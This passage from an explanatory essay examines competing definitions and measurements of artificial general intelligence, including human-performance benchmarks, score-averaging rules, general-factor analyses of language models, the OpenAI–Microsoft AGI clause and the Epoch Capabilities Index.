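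The main problem is the word "useful". Goldfeder and colleagues restrict SAI to tasks with "utility" to exclude an endless supply of pointless ones, but admit they "have not as of yet precisely defined utility". They mention economic value and agreement within society as possible definitions, but leave the choice to others because they think it makes little difference to their argument.

Under this measure, which of two programs is closer to SAI depends on how useful we judge each task to be. Suppose program A learns to translate contracts in 1 day and to plan bus routes in 10, while program B needs 4 days for each. If the two tasks are equally useful, B learns faster, with an average of 4 days against 5.5. If translation is three times as useful as route planning, A learns faster, with a weighted average of 3.25 days against 4.

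Speed of learning is also ambiguous in a way that Chollet's formula is not. A program that has already read every law book will pick up a new area of law quickly, but its speed doesn't show whether it learns well or already knew most of the material. Measuring speed also requires deciding whether to count examples, hours or computing power, and how well a system must perform before it has "learned" a task. The definition sets no time limit either, so a system that needed a thousand years to master each skill would qualify.

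SAI has much the same fault that its proponents find in AGI, because people have to choose and weight the tasks and the proposal doesn't tell them how. The proposal also shows that its proponents' views are close to those of the people they criticize. Goldfeder and colleagues think it is realistic to aim for a machine that could learn to outperform people at any human task. Such a machine would meet ARC Prize's definition of AGI if it learned as efficiently as people do.

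## Defining AGI by human performance

Goldfeder and colleagues object to using people as the benchmark, but their own definition also relies on one. Many other definitions of AGI openly compare machines with people. These definitions draw fewer complaints about hidden human standards, but they still have to specify which people, which tasks and how well a machine must do.

### Most economically valuable work

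In OpenAI's 2018 charter, the term AGI refers to "highly autonomous systems" that do better than humans at "most economically valuable work". "Highly autonomous" seems to exclude tools that only help a worker, and the demand to do better than humans sets the standard above human level. Economic value determines which tasks count, so nobody has to decide which abilities make up intelligence.

The hardest word to interpret is "most". Suppose office work takes 40 percent of all working hours and earns 60 percent of all wages, and physical work accounts for the rest. A system that outperforms people at all office work but no physical work would then qualify by wages but not by hours. Wages also fall for work that machines can do cheaply, so a system that qualified at the old wages could fail to qualify at the new ones.

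Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, reviewed nine definitions, including this one. They point out that some abilities, such as emotional intelligence, have no clear market price, although they may help someone succeed as a chief executive. They also object that a system produces economic value only once somebody uses it, and laws or customs might prevent its use. They recommend judging what a system could do, whether or not anyone uses it.

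### Levels of performance and breadth

Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a grid in place of a single threshold. The grid classifies systems by how well they perform compared with people and by whether they are narrow or general. The examples in the table are theirs, from 2023.

| Level | Performance | Narrow system | General system |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better | SHRDLU, a language program from the 1970s | ChatGPT |
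| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri | None |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly | None |
| 4. Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue | None |
| 5. Superhuman | Better than everyone | AlphaFold | None |

The percentiles compare a system only with people who have the relevant skill, so its English writing is compared with that of fluent, literate adults. A general system's level is the one it reaches on most cognitive tasks, including learning new skills and knowing when to ask for help. In 2023 ChatGPT was already "Competent" at short essays and simple programs, but Morris and colleagues rated it "Emerging" overall because it did worse at most other tasks. They think "Competent AGI" best fits what most people have meant by AGI.

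The grid can be used to rank general systems, including those above the human range, but it doesn't define when a system counts as general. Morris and colleagues don't list the tasks or say what share of them a system must pass. They expect the share to be very high but below 100 percent, since people are inconsistent too. A system that is "Competent" at 92 out of 100 tasks is a Competent AGI if the requirement is 90, but not if it is 95. They suggest that testers keep adding tasks until the only failures left are too unusual to matter in practice. This procedure is sensible, but someone has to judge which failures matter.

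In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) criticize Morris and colleagues for treating generality as all or nothing, and instead distinguish five levels based on the number and variety of tasks an agent has mastered (*Defining AI Agents*, 2026). The fourth level requires success in a majority of human cognitive domains, so applying it depends on how the domains are divided. If arithmetic, algebra and geometry are separate domains, mathematics counts three times as much as it would if they were one.

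### The abilities of a well-educated adult

In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) give the kind of list that Morris and colleagues left for later. They define AGI as AI with at least the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". To make this testable, they use the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory of human intelligence. Psychologists built this theory from a century of research on which test scores tend to rise and fall together, and most of the main IQ tests now follow it.

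Hendrycks and colleagues adapted it into ten domains worth 10 points each. A total of 100 means AGI.

| Domain | Example of a task | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the typos in a passage | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve a calculus problem | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Plan a trip that meets several conditions | 0 | 7 |
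| Working memory | Put a few nonsense words in alphabetical order | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Recall what someone said yesterday | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List many uses for a pencil | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Find the way through a maze | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Say whether two rhythms are the same | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Copy as much text as possible in a minute | 3 | 3 |
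| Total | | 27 | 57 |

Each domain has smaller parts with their own points. Retrieval, for example, has 6 points for fluency and 4 for not making things up. Both models got 4 of the fluency points and none of the points for not making things up. On-the-spot reasoning includes 1 point for working out an unstated sorting rule from feedback, which GPT-5 did not earn. Later models would probably do better, judging by their results on ARC-AGI-3.

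The definition specifies tasks but no fixed set of questions. Anyone can test a system with the best material available, and answering the printed examples correctly isn't enough, so it is harder for a company to raise its model's score by training on the test. However, two graders can give the same model different scores, and Hendrycks and colleagues leave readers to decide whether a grader's judgment is reasonable.

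The project's website lists scores for only GPT-4 and GPT-5, so Hendrycks and colleagues offer no official score for the much stronger models of late 2026. The 57 percent is GPT-5's score from 2025 and does not measure how close current models are to AGI.

A few months before this definition appeared, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) wrote in *Superintelligence Strategy* that the term AGI was "not very useful" and that there was no clear finish line. They wanted policymakers to watch for specific dangerous abilities, such as expert virology and sophisticated cyberattacks. The two papers conflict less than they seem to, because *A Definition of AGI* treats AI that could cause a pandemic or wage cyberwar as separate from AGI, and notes that some dangerous kinds of AI could arrive first. They still differ on the finish line, which *A Definition of AGI* sets at a score of 100.

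### How to combine the scores

Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that giving each domain the same weight is a choice. GPT-5's score would rise from 57 to about 66 percent if knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics counted double. It would fall to about 49 percent if speed and the two kinds of long-term memory counted double instead.

The rule for combining the scores can matter much more than the weights. Suppose a system scores 0.9 on nine abilities and 0 on the tenth. Its arithmetic mean, the ordinary average, is 0.81. Its geometric mean, the tenth root of all ten scores multiplied together, is 0. If the pass mark is 0.8, the system passes under the arithmetic mean but fails under the geometric mean. A second system that scores 0.6 on every ability gets 0.6 under both rules, so the two rules also rank the systems in opposite orders.

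The ordinary average lets strengths make up for weaknesses. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, argues that general intelligence shouldn't work this way, because a severe weakness in memory or reasoning holds back everything that depends on it. Fourati uses a family of averages with an adjustable exponent *p*. For scores *s*₁ to *s*ₙ,

M_p = ((*s*₁^*p* + … + *s*ₙ^*p*) / *n*)^(1/*p*).

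When *p* is 1, this is the ordinary average. As *p* approaches 0, it becomes the geometric mean, and at −1 it is the harmonic mean, which penalizes low scores even more. If nine scores are 0.9 and the tenth is 0.1, the three averages are 0.82, 0.72 and 0.50. As *p* falls further, the result approaches the lowest score, 0.1.

Fourati's "coherence-based" measure averages the results for all values of *p* from −1 to 1. GPT-4 gets 7 percent and GPT-5 gets 24 percent, based on an earlier version of Hendrycks and colleagues' scores that gave GPT-5 a total of 58. Fourati also considers a hypothetical model that matches GPT-5 except that it scores 30 percent instead of 0 on memory storage. Its ordinary average is only 3 points higher than GPT-5's, but its coherence score is much higher.

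GPT-5 has a score of exactly zero, which should make its geometric mean 0, but Fourati reports 16 percent because the calculation replaces zeros with a tiny positive number to keep the formulas from breaking down. The reported figure matches replacing zeros with one millionth of full marks. Using one billionth instead would halve the figure to about 8 percent with no change in GPT-5's performance.

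Fourati also notes that GPT-5's results on ARC-AGI-2, between about 10 and 18 percent, are closer to 24 percent than to 58. This is weak support because the percentages measure different things, and a harder or easier set of puzzles would have produced a different match.

The strictest rules also give odd results for people. After brain surgery in 1953, Henry Molaison could form hardly any new long-term memories, yet he scored above average on IQ tests. A geometric mean of his ability scores would put him near zero. The missing ability mattered a great deal, since he needed constant care, but few people would say he had almost no general intelligence.

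The choice of averaging rule makes no difference at the 100 percent threshold that Hendrycks and colleagues set for AGI. No domain can score above 100 percent, so their average reaches 100 only if every domain does, and then all of Fourati's averages are 100 too. The rule does matter when measuring how close a system is to AGI, or when using a lower threshold. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a system with a total of 90 percent but no memory storage would have a form of amnesia, and they recommend publishing all ten domain scores along with the total.

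*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a newer framework from Google DeepMind, does not combine scores into a total. It also divides cognition into ten faculties, but its list includes attention, social cognition and metacognition, which covers how well a system monitors its own thinking. Mathematics is not a separate faculty, and speed is measured separately because it depends partly on hardware. For each faculty, the framework proposes reporting the percentage of people that a system outperforms. It does not yet score any real systems, because several faculties, including learning and attention, lack good tests.

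A profile like this shows serious weaknesses that an average could hide, but it can rank one system above another overall only if that system does at least as well on every measure and better on at least one.

### Which people

All these definitions refer to human performance, but they compare machines with very different groups of people. Morris and colleagues compare a system with skilled adults separately for each task. No individual meets their standard for Competent AGI, because nobody is as good as the typical trained accountant, translator, chemist and programmer in all of their fields. In *Do we already have AGI?*, Benjamin Todd defends this choice by arguing that employers hire specialists, not people picked at random. The comparison makes sense for predicting the effect on jobs, but it is a severe test of general intelligence, since every human would fail it.

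Hendrycks and colleagues say they don't want a "superhuman aggregate" of what all educated people know, but a full score requires calculus, European history, art history and chemistry, as well as good hearing and quick reactions. They explain that 100 percent represents someone who has mastered everything on the list, which is more than having a college degree. Many well-educated adults would therefore score below 100 percent, even though the standard is named after them.

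Burnell and colleagues propose comparing machines with a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school. Even in that sample, it would be unusual for someone to be above the median in all ten faculties. If the faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would be. Human abilities tend to be correlated, so the real share is higher, but it must be well below half. A machine just above the median in every faculty would therefore have a better-balanced profile than most people.

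### Which tasks and tools

The choice of tasks can exclude people who are plainly intelligent. Helen Keller, who was deaf and blind from early childhood, graduated from college and wrote several books, but she would have lost most of the 20 points that Hendrycks and colleagues give for visual and auditory processing. Burnell and colleagues allow that a system may not need every sense to behave intelligently. Their taxonomy covers sight and hearing in detail but not touch or smell, whose importance for intelligent behavior they consider unclear.

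Tools cause a similar problem. Most people can't multiply two ten-digit numbers in their heads, but they can with pencil and paper, and with a calculator it takes them seconds. One of Todd's readers objects that human ability varies so much with tools and time that any human standard is arbitrary. Morris and colleagues leave open whether the people in a comparison may use tools, and suggest that it depends on the purpose. For example, a test of whether a self-driving car is safe enough should compare it with a person driving a modern car with its usual safety features.

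Hendrycks and colleagues are stricter about machines, calling it a "contortion" when a model uses web searches to make up for unreliable recall, or rereads a huge amount of text because it can't store new memories. Burnell and colleagues would test the whole system, including its built-in tools, and give the people it is compared with the same tools. They acknowledge that if everyone can search the internet, a history quiz no longer measures memory. It still measures whether someone can answer questions about history, which is what most users care about.

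Human performance can still be a useful standard, but "human-level" is incomplete without the people, tasks, time and tools used in the comparison, just as an IQ score is incomplete without a reference group. Reporting these details lets others check the result.

### Whether a human standard can be general

Goldfeder and colleagues consider it inconsistent to define generality by what people can do, because people are specialized. This objection doesn't defeat these definitions, because they treat the human range as a minimum and allow for systems broader than a human being. Morris and colleagues suggest that a superintelligence might also decode thoughts from brain signals or communicate with animals, and Burnell and colleagues note that some machines already perceive their surroundings with lasers. A system with these extra abilities could still meet either group's standard.

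A human standard is less fair to systems that are broad in an unfamiliar way. Aliens who had worked out the laws of physics and built spacecraft would fail a test of human abilities if they couldn't see, hear or understand a human joke, but it would be absurd to call them narrow. Passing such a test is therefore good evidence that a system is general, while failing it is much weaker evidence that the system is narrow.

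"Human-level AI" might be a more accurate name for what these definitions describe, and Todd reports that the policy researcher Helen Toner has suggested it. But that name can also mislead. Genewein and colleagues expect the first AGI to be superhuman at many tasks, because today's systems are already far better than people at some tasks and catch up at others only later.

### Whether AGI has already arrived

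In 2026 Chen, Belkin, Bergen and Danks argued in *Nature* that AGI already exists. They don't think general intelligence requires perfection or mastery of every subject, since no person has either. Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig had already argued in a 2023 essay that the language models of the time counted as AGI because they could handle so many topics, languages and kinds of task. Morris and colleagues replied that a system also has to handle them reliably.

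In early 2026 Todd argued that AGI had not arrived under any of the four definitions he considered most prominent, including those of OpenAI, Morris and colleagues, and Hendrycks and colleagues. He said models were still worse than almost everyone at managing projects lasting more than a couple of days, learning from long experience, and dealing with people trying to cheat them. Around the same time, Hassabis said AGI could arrive in five years. In July 2026 LeCun objected to claims that AGI was here by pointing to the limits of robots.

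One way to tell factual disagreements from verbal ones is to ask whether people would still disagree if they all accepted the same result for every test.

| Question | What would settle it |
|---|---|
| Can a model manage a project for a month? | Trials |
| Can a robot do housework in an unfamiliar home? | Trials |
| Do physical tasks count towards AGI? | A choice of tasks |
| Does one missing ability disqualify a system? | A choice of how to combine scores |
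| Would better software around a model fix its weaknesses? | Building and testing the software |
| Does a model count before anyone builds that software? | A choice between potential and present ability |

Todd's list of weaknesses consists of factual claims, some of which may be out of date after a year of rapid progress. LeCun's objection combines a fact about robots with a choice about which tasks should count. The definitions by Morris and colleagues and by Hendrycks and colleagues both leave out physical skills, so under them a robot's clumsiness is evidence against AGI only if it comes from poor perception or planning. Clumsiness would matter a great deal under Gubrud's original definition, which covered industrial and military operations.

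Chen and colleagues could accept every item on Todd's list and still say that AGI is here, because their definition requires less. Part of Todd's answer is that the human level is a natural place to draw the line, because an AI that could do almost everything people do would act more like additional workers than like a tool, and could dramatically speed up science and economic growth. He also fears that if people already call something less capable "AGI", they will conclude that AGI was never a big deal. These are reasons for using the word in one way, but no experiment could show that the other use is mistaken.

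### Whether the vagueness does any harm

Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, thinks the vagueness used to be harmless. In a 2026 essay she describes AGI as a "fuzzy cloud" of related ideas. When all AI was narrow, the term was clear enough as a label for something much more capable, and it mattered little which of these ideas people had in mind. Now AI systems meet some people's definitions and fall far short of others'. The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving has compared the term to a plan to drive to the Bay Area, which is a clear enough destination for someone in Chicago but not for someone already in Oakland.

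Toner had expected less trouble if AI improved evenly, because a system might then meet all the definitions at about the same time. Since its abilities are uneven, AI could meet one definition long before it meets the next. She recommends naming the specific event one means, such as AI fully automating AI research or no longer needing people to supply its energy and chips.

This is good advice for forecasts and policies. If a law took effect "when AGI arrives", people would argue about what the term means just when they needed to decide quickly. Even a more specific term like "fully automated AI research" needs a standard for how good the research must be and how much human help is allowed, but people who disagree about it are at least disagreeing about the same activity.

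Evidence may also be unable to end the disagreement. The philosopher W. B. Gallie used "essentially contested concepts" for terms in politics, art and morality whose proper use people dispute endlessly because the terms both describe and praise. In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones (2026) argues that AGI has several features of such a concept, though perhaps not all. The paper considers the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult at many cognitive tasks. Using evidence from 2024 and 2025, it finds that the claim holds under a definition based on task performance but not under definitions like Chollet's or Hendrycks and colleagues'. Under OpenAI's economic definition, the answer is unclear without evidence about whether machines are replacing workers.

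Aguilera Briones did all the scoring alone, so others need to check the exact results. The general point is sound, but the dispute may be less permanent than Aguilera Briones suggests. Astronomers argued about whether Pluto was a planet until they voted on a definition in 2006, and most textbooks followed. A vote on AGI would be harder because more depends on it. As Aguilera Briones points out, the answer can affect company valuations and regulation, and some of the definitions come from companies with a financial interest in the result.

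For several years, one such interest was written into a contract. Microsoft began investing in OpenAI in 2019, and under their agreement it would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI achieved AGI. In *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) traces how the two companies tried to make this clause workable. The charter's wording was too loose for a contract. According to a press report he quotes, the companies agreed in 2023 that OpenAI would have AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profits its earliest investors were entitled to, about $100 billion.

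A profit figure is easier to check than "most economically valuable work", but it doesn't measure generality. Hendrycks and colleagues observe that the iPhone earns billions without being intelligent. Conversely, a broadly capable system might earn little if competitors sold something similar for almost nothing.

In October 2025 the companies agreed that a panel of independent experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI (Microsoft, 2025). OpenAI would keep sharing revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI, and Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until then or through 2030, whichever came first. OpenAI therefore had a financial reason to want AGI declared early and Microsoft had a reason to want it declared late, which explains why they wanted outside judges. But the panel would still need a definition, either the contract's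 or its own, and neither company had published the one in the contract.

OpenAI (2026) announced new terms with Microsoft on April 27, 2026. OpenAI's revenue payments now run through 2030, are capped at a fixed total, and are "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", according to Microsoft's announcement. Microsoft keeps its license to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, but the license is no longer exclusive. Willison and Directions on Microsoft (2026), a firm that follows the company, both conclude that the AGI clause is gone. *OpenAI redefines its mission* (heise online, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, published new principles the same month that gave AGI less prominence than the 2018 charter had.

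## Whether capability can be put on a single scale

Definitions based on human performance set a standard that a system either meets or doesn't. Calling one system "more intelligent than" another requires ranking them, which is hard when each is better than the other at some tasks.

### Ranking without weights

Suppose system A scores 9 on one ability and 3 on another, while system B scores 5 and 6. Neither is better at both. If the two abilities count equally, A leads 12 to 11. If the second ability counts double, B leads 17 to 15. They tie when the second ability counts a third more than the first.

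Both of them dominate a system C that scores 4 and 2, so the weights matter only for ranking A against B.

The longer the list of abilities, the less often one system dominates another by leading at all of them. If leading at one ability were independent of leading at another, one of two evenly matched systems would lead at all of ten abilities in only 1 of 512 comparisons on average. But if abilities are strongly correlated, dominance is common, and different ways of weighting the abilities usually rank systems in the same order. A single scale therefore works better the more strongly abilities are correlated, which researchers can measure.

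### The general factor in people

The "g factor" that Goertzel's term echoes goes back to 1904, when the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who score well on one mental test tend to score well on others. A correlation measures the strength of this tendency. It is 1 if two sets of scores rise and fall in perfect step, and 0 if they are unrelated. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023) gives an average correlation of about 0.45 to 0.5 between people's scores on a wide range of mental tests.

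Psychologists summarize this pattern with a general factor. The simplest way to extract one is principal component analysis, which finds the weighted total of the test scores that accounts for as much as possible of the variation between people. Factor analysis is similar but also allows for errors peculiar to each test. If *k* tests all have the same correlation *r* with one another, the first component accounts for a share of

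(1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*) / *k*.

If ten tests have an average correlation of 0.45 with one another, the general factor accounts for about 50 percent of the variance in scores, compared with 10 percent if the tests were unrelated. The 40 to 50 percent typically found in people is therefore largely another way of reporting the average correlation.

*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) notes that the general factor predicts education, job performance and health, and that general factors from different sets of tests correlate with one another at above 0.95. But this doesn't show that people have a single underlying ability. Spearman thought they did, and described it as a kind of mental energy.

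In 1916 the psychologist Godfrey Thomson offered a rival explanation, that each test draws on many small abilities and different tests draw on some of the same ones. If a mind had 100 unrelated abilities and each test used a random 50, any two tests would share about 25, which gives a correlation of 25/50, or 0.5. Psychologists find correlations of about that size, yet this mind has no general ability. A third explanation is that skills help one another develop, as reading builds vocabulary. The weighted total could be the same in all three cases and would predict equally well, so the correlations alone can't show which explanation is right.

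### Why the population matters

A correlation describes a group, and it can change when the group does. Taller children aged 5 to 12 tend to read better because height and reading ability both increase with age, but height barely predicts reading ability among adults. Similarly, adding a few hundred pocket calculators to a study of people would largely remove the correlation between arithmetic and vocabulary.

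*Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* argues that in people, skill at the puzzles in IQ tests may go with a broader set of abilities. Language models can score above the human average on these tests, but it doesn't follow that they have the same broader abilities. Evidence of a general factor of intelligence in people is therefore not evidence of one in machines.

### General factors in AI models

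Several researchers have looked for a single scale of capability by treating AI models like people taking mental tests, with benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) as the tests. Ilić and Gignac applied factor analysis to language models from the Hugging Face website, after cutting 3,862 entries to 591 to remove near copies. *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023) applied factor analysis to fewer models and more varied tasks. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) used principal component analysis on models not yet trained to follow instructions. *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (2025), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, applied principal component analysis to newer benchmarks.

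| Study | Models | Tests | Share of variation explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66% by one factor |
| Burnell, Hao and colleagues | 29 | 27 | 82% by three factors |
| Ruan and colleagues | 77 | 8 | Nearly 80% by one component, about 97% by three |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% by one component |
| Epoch AI | Those with at least 8 scores | Benchmarks created since 2023 | About half by one component |

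In all of these studies, models that did well on one test usually did well on others. The average correlation in Ilić and Gignac's sample was 0.73, well above the figure for humans. But the percentages are hard to compare, because a set of similar tests will produce a strong factor. Three of Ilić and Gignac's 12 tests covered different areas of knowledge but correlated with each other at 0.98 or 0.99, so they were almost the same test. None of the 12 tested spatial ability.

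Burnell, Hao and colleagues found separate factors for comprehension, reasoning and predicting the next word. Models trained to follow instructions tended to reason better but predict text worse, a trade-off that a single score would hide. But with only 29 models, their analysis fitted the data rather poorly.

Progress over time is a bigger problem for these studies, because newer models are better at nearly everything, just as older children are both taller and better at reading. Epoch AI reports a median correlation of 0.73 between different benchmarks' rankings, but warns that including models from widely separated years raises such figures. When Krakauer removed the trend over time, the first component's share fell from 90 to 77 percent, so progress is only part of the explanation, at least in that small sample.

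Size may be another part. In the Oxford master's thesis *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2026) analyzed 4,395 models on 19 kinds of task and argues that the dominant factor mostly reflects the number of parameters, the adjustable values in a neural network. When Kearns treated size as a cause of the models' abilities, the dominant factor disappeared. Size is not an ability, but it could be why abilities improve together. In that case, the factor should become less useful as developers find ways to improve models without enlarging them.

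Krakauer thinks AI models are already becoming more specialized. On four benchmarks, the first component's share of the variance fell from 92 percent for models released between March 2023 and March 2024 to 64 percent for those released from September 2024 on. But the later group contained only four models, far too few to establish a trend. Krakauer also reports that most of the correlations left after subtracting the general factor were negative, averaging −0.24, and takes this as a sign of specialization. The subtraction alone would produce about the same average, because once the common part of five scores is removed, the remainders must roughly add up to zero. That makes their average correlation about −0.25 whether or not the models specialize.

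Epoch AI contrasts two explanations that closely parallel Spearman and Thomson's disagreement. In the "deep" explanation, one underlying ability improves performance on everything, while in the "contingent" one, developers work on each skill separately because customers want them all. Either would produce much the same benchmark scores. Epoch AI also found a weak second component, on which models scored higher if they were good at working as agents but worse at vision and mathematics. The five models with the highest scores on it were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, hence the name "Claudiness". This is slight evidence for the contingent explanation, because Anthropic's concentration on coding agents had not made its models exceptional at mathematics.

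### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) turns the common pattern into one number per model. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method. Each model has a capability *C*, and each benchmark has a difficulty *D* and a slope α, which is high if a small gain in capability makes a large difference to the score. The expected score is

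σ(α × (*C* − *D*)), where σ(*x*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*x*)).

This is the same kind of S-shaped curve as in the Elo system, with the benchmark in place of the opponent. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50 percent. If the slope is 1, a model 2 units above the difficulty should score 88 percent.

The formula can be used to compare models that took different tests. Suppose model X scores 88 percent on an easy benchmark and 50 percent on a hard one, and both benchmarks have a slope of 1. The hard benchmark is then 2 units more difficult. If model Y took only the hard benchmark and scored 73 percent, it is 1 unit above that benchmark and 3 above the easy one, so it should score about 95 percent on the easy one. The real calculation finds the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best fit all the results at once. Ho and colleagues started with 1,324 scores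 from 179 models and 38 benchmarks, only about a fifth of the possible combinations.

Ho and colleagues write that capability "of course" cannot be captured cleanly by one number, but they wanted to see how far the simplest approach would go. They compared their single-number estimates with models' "time horizons", a measure from the research organization METR of the longest tasks, in human working time, that an AI can complete at a given success rate. The estimates accounted for 85 percent of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon, compared with a median of 62 percent for single benchmarks.

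However, the formula rests on the strong assumption that a model with higher capability should do better on every benchmark, and it treats every exception as error. This makes it hard to put people on the same scale, because no single value of *C* for people could fit their results on both visual puzzles and graduate-level science questions. Most people find puzzles like those in ARC-AGI-1 easy but do little better than guessing on the science questions, while many models have shown the opposite pattern.

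### What a score of 174 means

*The Epoch Brief*, Epoch AI's newsletter of November 11, 2026, lists a record ECI of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2, up from the previous record of 169 for GPT-6 Astra. The scale has no natural zero and no maximum. Epoch AI fixed it by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so Fable's 5-point lead is a quarter of the distance between those two models.

Fable's score of 174 is 3 percent higher than 169, but that doesn't mean Fable is 3 percent more capable. If Epoch AI had set the two reference models at 30 and 50 instead, the scores would be 74 and 69, and the same lead would be 7 percent. The scores are also unrelated to IQ, since no human scores were used to calculate them. They can change when Epoch AI adds results and repeats the calculation. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives Astra's score as 166.

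Lee's analysis also contains a real case of the two-ability example. At that point Astra led Claude Fable 5.1 overall by 166 to 164 and had the highest mathematics score of any model. But Fable 5.1 led in software engineering by 167 to 164, so neither model was ahead in both.

A record score also doesn't mean that a model can do a person's job. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them, not even the two at the top of the index, met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees.

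It is harder to tell whether equal distances on the scale are equal gains in capability. Epoch AI says that in theory a rise from 100 to 110 should be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. The essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues in reply that the distances come from the assumed curve. If each benchmark could have a curve of its own shape, stretching some parts of the scale and squeezing others would change the distances between models but not their order, and the scale would fit the scores just as well.

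This affects claims about the speed of progress. Ho and colleagues found that the capability of the best models rose in a straight line, by about 0.55 of their original units a year. By their conversion, a rise of that size multiplies the time horizon by about 7.6. The same progress is steady on one graph and exponential on the other, and neither graph shows which is the true shape of growth in intelligence. The essay's objection is a good reason to distrust talk of intelligence doubling, but it doesn't affect the rankings.

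### Intelligence with many dimensions

Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, argues in his 2017 essay *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* that intelligence is not a single dimension, and that "smarter than humans" is therefore meaningless. He points out that a squirrel can remember where it hid thousands of nuts and that a calculator is far better than humans at arithmetic.

Kelly's premise is right, but the conclusion doesn't follow. The size of a box has three dimensions, yet a shoebox is clearly smaller than a wardrobe because it is smaller in all three. It is less clear whether a shoebox is smaller than a long, thin box for a fishing rod. One could compare their volumes, but someone who needs to store a fishing rod will care about length. The squirrel and the calculator are like the fishing-rod box, since each is better than us at one thing and worse at most others. They show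 only that some comparisons depend on how much weight we give each ability.

*Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* calls an intelligence "strange" if its strengths and weaknesses don't follow the human pattern, for example if it combines superhuman insight with errors that few people would make. The paper argues that any formula for reducing such a profile to one number would be arbitrary, because another formula, about as plausible, would give a very different result. It therefore warns against drawing broad conclusions from narrow evidence. An image classifier that mistakes a strawberry for a toy poodle has a blind spot, but so do people, who fall for optical illusions.

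The paper adds that a single scale loses much information "to the extent correlations among different dimensions are weak". The correlations are surely weak in a sample of bats, chess programs and self-driving cars, but they are strong among language models' benchmark scores, so two sensible formulas will usually rank models several years apart the same way. The argument is stronger against comparisons between models of the same generation, or between a model and a person.

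Recent models are much better in some fields than in others. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) rank GPT-6.2 Astra first overall on 206 tasks from 11 fields, including chip design, law and biology, but call it bad at software engineering, one of the 11. They deliberately left out fields such as real estate, where they expect the best models to matter less. A different choice of fields could have put another model first.

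Models also differ greatly in what they do when they don't know something. The testing firm Artificial Analysis asks factual questions and measures how often a model that can't give the right answer guesses instead of admitting that it doesn't know. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* (November 2026) reports a rate of 59 percent for GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort, although Astra ranked second on the firm's overall index. *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...* (October 2026) reports a rate of 4 percent for Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

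Suppose one model knows the answers to 700 of 1,000 questions and guesses at 59 percent of the rest, giving 177 wrong answers. Another knows only 500 but guesses at 4 percent of the rest, giving 20 wrong answers. The first would win a quiz with no penalty for mistakes, but a hospital might well prefer the second. Which model ranks higher depends on how bad a wrong answer is in a given use, and further testing can't determine that.

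### Measuring generality instead

In *On the Measure of a Model*, Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025) propose measuring generality instead of intelligence. They distinguish three assumptions behind intelligence tests for AI: that a system should handle many tasks, that some fixed set of tasks is the right one to test, and that a real property called intelligence explains success. They think only the first is necessary. Someone building a robot to play handball, badminton and polo can measure how well it plays all three without assuming that it has an "athletic intelligence".

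Dhar and colleagues define generality as a system's expected performance over a distribution of tasks. This is a sensible way to avoid the dispute between Spearman and Thomson, but someone still has to choose the distribution, which determines how much each task counts. In this respect their definition resembles Legg and Hutter's formula without the rule that simpler environments count for more.

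They also argue that an average isn't enough, since two systems could have the same average even if one fails only on easy tasks and the other only on hard ones. They therefore add a second measure, which is 1 divided by the spread of a system's successes across tasks ordered by difficulty. A system that succeeds at everything up to some difficulty and fails at everything harder should count as general, while one with scattered successes should not.

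But the measure can give a more capable system a much lower value. By the paper's formula, a system that solves every task up to difficulty 2 and nothing harder has a generality of about 1.2. A system that solves every task up to difficulty 10 has a generality of about 0.11, even though it can do everything the first system can and more. The measure might be useful for comparing systems of similar ability, but a high value can't be what people mean by "general" in AGI.

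It also needs a single scale of difficulty, which brings back the original problem. Dhar and colleagues tie difficulty to the resources needed to solve a task, but those resources depend on who or what is solving it. Long multiplication is harder than recognizing a friend's face for a person, but far easier for a computer.

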